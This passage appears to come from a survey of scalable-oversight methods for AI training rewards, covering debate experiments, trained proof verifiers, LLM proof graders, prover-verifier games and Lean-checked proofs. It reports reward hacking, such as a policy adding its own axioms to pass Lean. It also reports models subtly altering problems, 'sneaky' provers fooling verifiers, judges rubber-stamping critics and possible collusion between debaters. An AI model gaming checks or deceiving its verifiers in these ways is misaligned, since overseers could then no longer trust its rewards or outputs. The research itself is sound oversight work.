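| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Maths | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

The critic's first message provided nearly all the benefit. In the three pairings from the original study that gained from debate, judges gave the same verdict with and without the later rounds in 94–99% of cases. Most of the benefit came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. Their false-positive rate fell by 7 to 10 points, while they rejected about as many right answers as before. But the size of the gain depends on the judge's instructions. A simpler prompt cut debate's lead over consultancy on code from 14.0 points to 7.3.

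Elasky and colleagues count debate as successful in five of eight comparisons with showing the judge an answer and its defence. An ordinary reward judge sees no separate defence, so the answer-only column is a better baseline for training. Against that baseline, debate clearly helped only in the first four rows. In mathematics with gpt-oss, it mostly undid the harm the defence had caused.

One reader objected that a judge can get a higher macro-F1 merely by accepting and rejecting more evenly. Elasky and colleagues recalculated the results using the measure Zhou calls discrimination, and the five gains over consultancy remained.

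According to the original study, debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of taking them on trust. In a programming task about trees described by Elasky and colleagues, the judge without a critic accepted code that failed to reject some impossible inputs. When there was a critic, it pointed out that the subtree sizes in a tree with n nodes must add up to at least 2n − 1. For n = 3 the minimum is 5, so the code should have rejected a requested total of 3. The judge derived the bound itself, traced that case through the code and rejected the answer.

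In another task, the critic correctly pointed out that the code failed for n = 0. The gpt-oss judge wrongly claimed in a table that the code handled this case separately, and confidently accepted the answer. Among the correct verdicts on programming tasks that the researchers reviewed, this judge did its own checking in 67–82% without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. The judges that gained from debate did their own checking in 78–100%, with or without a critic.

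In their updated account, Elasky and colleagues are less confident that even the better judges check properly. For the stronger Qwen pair, the judge's recall, or the share of cases it identified correctly, was 87.5% when the critic was right and 46.6% when it was wrong. They now think the judge is "likely just rubber stamping" the critic's view. Some of the drop may reflect shared weaknesses, since questions that mislead a critic are probably harder for the judge too, and both models come from the same family. A judge can also write out its own derivation and still let the critic's conclusion guide it.

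This matters more once training begins. If a critic is free to agree, a judge can do well by copying its verdict. Kenton and colleagues' trained critic objected to almost everything, so the judge could learn very little from the fact that it objected and had to examine the objection itself.

It is unclear how much the critic needs to train. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training by generating many solutions and critiques and favouring those that did best with the judge. On programming tasks without a critic, stronger selection made solutions more convincing but less accurate. Adding an ordinary critic largely prevented this, and selecting better critiques added almost no further benefit. But in early runs by Kenton and colleagues, a critic that did not train alongside the answerer was no better than no critic. Arcadia's main tests covered only 28 questions, and selecting among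 existing critiques can't produce the new tactics that reinforcement learning might find.

### Is it harder to lie than to refute a lie?

Irving and colleagues base their proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The main argument for this claim is that a liar must keep a whole account consistent, while an opponent needs to find only one false part.

Suppose a debater states how many primes there are below about a million and how many are in each half of that range. If the total is false, at least one of the half counts must be false too, and the opponent points to it. The debater then splits that half in the same way. After about 20 splits, a single number is left, and the judge can test whether it is prime without ever having to count the primes. If both debaters play perfectly, a debater who gave the true total can't lose. More generally, perfect play would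 in principle let a judge limited to quick (polynomial-time) checks settle any problem in PSPACE, a class thought to be far larger than what the judge could solve alone.

Experiments also support this. In the pixel game, the debater arguing for the true digit usually won. In Khan, Hughes and colleagues' debates, models won more often when they argued for the right answer, and this advantage grew as they became more persuasive. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues also found that stronger debaters made judges more accurate across a range of tasks, though the effect was smaller.

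But finding the flaw is not enough if the judge can't recognise it. A dishonest debater can build a long argument whose error has no short explanation, which researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* describes earlier debates in which the honest side could not answer such arguments simply and concisely. The prime example avoids this problem because every disagreement splits into smaller ones that the judge can eventually check. A judge may also believe something that both debaters know is false. Irving and colleagues worry that people will judge an argument by whether they already agree with its conclusion.

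The critic can also lie about a correct solution, and the answerer then has to refute the lie. In Kenton and colleagues' main experiment, the answerer spoke first and could not reply, so it had to write a solution that would hold up against objections it had not seen. The collapse under unlimited critiques suggests that attacking the truth can be easier than defending it, at least before a judge that favors length.

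Theorists have designed several protocols to deal with obfuscated arguments, including prover–estimator debate. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou tested it using reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. They report misaligned incentives, even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

Debate also depends on both sides trying to win. Kenton and colleagues warn that already misaligned models could collude to fool the judge, so they propose starting with models that do not yet collude and using the competing rewards to keep them from starting.

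## Proofs, where the argument contains what the judge must check

In most of the cases so far, the judge needed something that the answer did not contain, such as a photograph, a passage or the name of a novel's author. A complete mathematical proof contains everything the judge must check. For example, to prove that the sum of two odd numbers is even, we can write them as 2a + 1 and 2b + 1, where a and b are integers. Their sum is 2a + 2b + 2 = 2(a + b + 1), which is even. A reader who knows what "odd" and "even" mean can confirm each step without an answer key.

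Judging the argument is enough if the argument is complete and the judge can follow every step. Both conditions are hard to meet. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) points out that one wrong step can leave the rest of a proof locally valid, with no visible sign of the error. The proof must also be of the right statement. *QED* (2026), which describes a system for writing proofs, reports cases where models subtly changed the problem, for example by strengthening an assumption, and then gave a plausible proof of the altered version.

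### Training a verifier, and checking its criticisms

Most theorems have no final answer, so a model can't be rewarded for matching one. When a problem does have a final answer, rewarding a match can reward faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a language model, the verifier, to score proofs, and used its scores to reward the generator, the model that writes the proofs. The verifier sees the problem, the proof and a set of grading rules, but no reference solution.

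Mathematicians supplied the first scores, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound one with minor errors or missing details, and 0 to one with a fatal flaw. The verifier lists the flaws it finds and then scores the proof. Its reward is 1 minus the difference between its score and the mathematicians' score.

This reward doesn't depend on the criticisms. A verifier that correctly gives a bad proof 0 earns the full reward even if the flaws it lists don't exist. Experts therefore graded a set of criticisms too. Shao and colleagues trained a meta-verifier on these grades to judge whether the listed flaws are real and justify the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. However, these ratings came from the same meta-verifier whose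 ratings were used to train the verifier, so the real improvement may be smaller.

### Rewarding the generator for admitting flaws

When Shao and colleagues asked the generator to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They made the self-assessment part of the reward:

0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m.

Here, s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the generator's score for it, and m is the meta-verifier's rating of the self-assessment. If the verifier scores a proof 0, a generator that claims it is perfect earns nothing, while one that describes the flaws accurately earns 0.24. A perfect proof with an accurate self-assessment earns 1.

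The formula measures honesty against the verifier's score, not against the truth. If the generator detected a fatal flaw that both the verifier and the meta-verifier missed, it would earn 0.76 for rating its own proof 0 and 1 for rating it perfect. The reward therefore encourages honesty only about flaws that the verifier can find.

### Keeping the verifier up to date

Shao and colleagues trained the generator and verifier in turn, because a better generator may make mistakes that a fixed verifier misses. In each round they trained the verifier, then started the generator from its weights. From the second round on, the verifier started from a model that combined the proving and checking skills of the previous round.

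The verifier also needed scores for the new proofs, and experts took longer and longer to provide them. An automatic procedure took over in the last two rounds:

1. The verifier analyses each proof many times.
2. The meta-verifier checks each analysis that reports a flaw, several times over, and a majority of its verdicts decides whether the analysis is valid.
3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score are valid, the proof receives that score. If no reported flaw holds up, it receives 1. The remaining proofs go to experts or are discarded.

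Repetition helps when the verifier notices a flaw only occasionally. If one analysis finds the flaw 20% of the time, at least one of eight independent analyses will find it 83% of the time. But if the verifier never recognises a certain kind of flaw, more analyses won't help. A proof with that flaw receives a 1, and the next verifier learns to accept it. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic scores agreed well with experts' judgements, which suggests that this rarely happened in their runs.

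Experts also graded the final model's competition proofs. For each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs, analysed each 64 times and refined the best, stopping when a proof passed all 64 analyses or after 16 rounds. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. The proofs of fully solved problems had passed all 64 analyses, and when the model didn't fully solve a problem, it usually identified the real flaws in its proofs.

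So the model's verdicts still tracked the truth after training, at least for its best proofs of 24 competition problems. A comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 problems is weaker evidence, because DeepSeek's own verifier scored the proofs, which favours a generator trained to satisfy it. Shao and colleagues report no control run with a fixed verifier, so it is unclear how much drift the retraining prevented.

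### Graders that accept plausible gaps

Ordinary language models are much less reliable as proof graders. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts assess 888 model-written proofs of university-level problems, then asked models to judge the same proofs without a reference solution. The table gives percentages, and its last column counts a rejection only if the judge's reasons also matched the experts' analysis.

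| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected for the right reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 78.9 | 26.7 | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 29.4 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0 | 51.0 | 39.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4 | 62.1 | 35.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2 | 61.3 | 32.0 |

GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but its reasons were wrong or incomplete in about a quarter of those cases. Being better at writing proofs didn't always make a model better at judging them. Claude Opus 4.8 proved more of the undergraduate problems than DeepSeek-V4-Pro (59% compared with 54%) but accepted twice as many invalid proofs.

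Kong and colleagues kept only proofs on which an earlier verifier gave inconsistent verdicts, so these judges would probably do better on ordinary proofs. But training on a judge's verdicts favours errors that are hard to spot, so results on these harder proofs may better reflect how a judge would perform when used as a reward.

*Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) examined 10 flawed solutions that its verifier had accepted. Many were incomplete but took an approach that could have led to a correct proof. A judge that recognises a promising approach may fill in the missing steps itself and credit the policy for them.

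Kong and colleagues trained their own verifier on experts' analyses, and they accept a proof only if the verifier approves it in all eight separate passes. If each pass independently accepted 50% of invalid proofs and 95% of valid ones, this rule would accept 0.4% of the invalid proofs but only 66% of the valid ones. In practice the passes share some mistakes, as panels of judges do, so the rule lowers both rates by less. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found a similar tradeoff with strict instructions, which helped small models find errors but also made them reject up to 37.3% of correct proofs.

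Giving a model a reference solution doesn't necessarily make it a reliable judge of proofs. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted subtle errors in 48 solutions to six olympiad problems, then had experts and models grade them from 0 to 7. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, two experts agreed at 0.76. The best model agreed with experts at only 0.53 when it had no reference solution or marking scheme. Providing both raised models' agreement by just 0.06 on average, and some smaller models did worse because they couldn't follow the reference. Some of the disagreement may be about how many points to deduct for an error rather than whether there is one.

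A judge also needs to know the subject, or it may be unable to check a proof that contains all the evidence. *Trust but Verify* (2026) argues that checking one step at a time is far easier than judging a whole argument, but its verifier's verdicts fell to near chance on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions.

Liu and colleagues report that learned reward models that score each step often help to select finished solutions but can suffer severe reward hacking in reinforcement learning. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes an experiment in which rephrasing a policy's answers removed 43% of the reward the policy had gained from such a model, which means that much of the gain had come from wording rather than logic.

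### Training a model to be easy to check

Developers can also train the policy to write arguments that a weaker judge can follow. At OpenAI, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues did this with grade-school arithmetic in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They first trained a model only to get the right answer, which raised its accuracy but made its solutions hard to read. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors checking these solutions as checking less optimised ones.

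In the game, a large prover writes solutions in either a helpful or a sneaky role. It gets the most reward when a small verifier gives a high rating to a correct solution in the helpful role or a wrong one in the sneaky role. The verifier then trains on labelled solutions from earlier rounds, so a trick that fooled it once is less likely to work again. In the main experiment, the verifier was pretrained with about a thousandth of the computing power used for the prover.

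Over successive rounds, the sneaky prover took longer to find convincing wrong solutions, and the helpful prover became more accurate. Seventy-five people then judged solutions, spending up to 45 seconds on each. They checked the final helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as those of the starting model, which solved far fewer problems. The helpful prover gained about half as much accuracy as a model trained on correctness alone. Sneaky solutions became harder for people to catch, but this result comes from a flawed pilot study in which 10 people saw the rounds in order.

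Kirchner and colleagues had the correct final answer to every problem and used it to train both models. They also tried rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier, as training on a blind judge would. They stopped each round when the prover's accuracy fell below 20%, or after 8,000 steps. Retraining the verifier on labelled examples generally delayed the fall in accuracy, and with some later verifiers accuracy never fell below 20%, so the labels did much to keep the reward tied to the truth.

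The game also worked badly when the verifier was ten times smaller than in the main experiment or as large as the prover. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it. DeepSeek's generator shares weights with its verifier but, unlike the sneaky prover, was not rewarded for being wrong.

To avoid the loss of accuracy, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proposes first training a solver for correctness. A second model, the translator, then learns to rewrite the solver's solutions in a form that a weaker model can check.

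### Proofs that a computer checks

Lean and Rocq are proof assistants, programs that check proofs written in a formal language. They accept a step only if it follows from fixed logical rules, so a confident tone or a persuasive comment has no effect. In the mathematical model in *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026), a language model may fail to prove a true statement, but it has no chance of getting a proof of a false one past the checker. *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (2026) notes that in practice, even mature checkers have had bugs that let invalid proofs through.

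Such a checker can reward individual steps as well as whole proofs. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses Lean to do both, so the policy gets information about which steps were valid even when the proof fails.

But a policy can exploit the setup around the checker. The Meituan LongCat Team's *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) trained a model with 560 billion parameters on rewards from Lean. Around step 80, the share of accepted proofs surged. The reward required Lean to accept the code and the target theorem to stay unchanged, but the policy could edit everything around the theorem. That let it cheat, for instance by adding its own axioms, which Lean accepts without proof.

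The team added a check of the surrounding code and resumed training from step 80. It then tested the exploiting model and the retrained one on 1,024 training problems. The table shows the percentage of proofs that passed each successive check.

| Check | Exploiting model, step 100 | Retrained model, step 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Lean accepts the code | 97.9 | 69.8 |
| The target theorem is also unchanged | 97.6 | 68.6 |
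| The surrounding code also contains no cheating | 27.9 | 48.7 |

The retrained model had a lower pass rate under the old checks but wrote many more valid proofs. It still cheated sometimes, since about 20% of its proofs passed the first two checks and failed the third.

Lean also can't check whether a formal statement means the same as the original problem. The LongCat team used a language model to filter out translations that changed the meaning, which brings back a judge that can make mistakes. The risk is greater when the policy writes the statement it has to prove. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) warns that models can earn reward by writing weak or empty specifications that are easy to verify. A specification for a sorting program might require only that the output be as long as the input, and the checker would then accept a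 valid proof about a program that doesn't sort.
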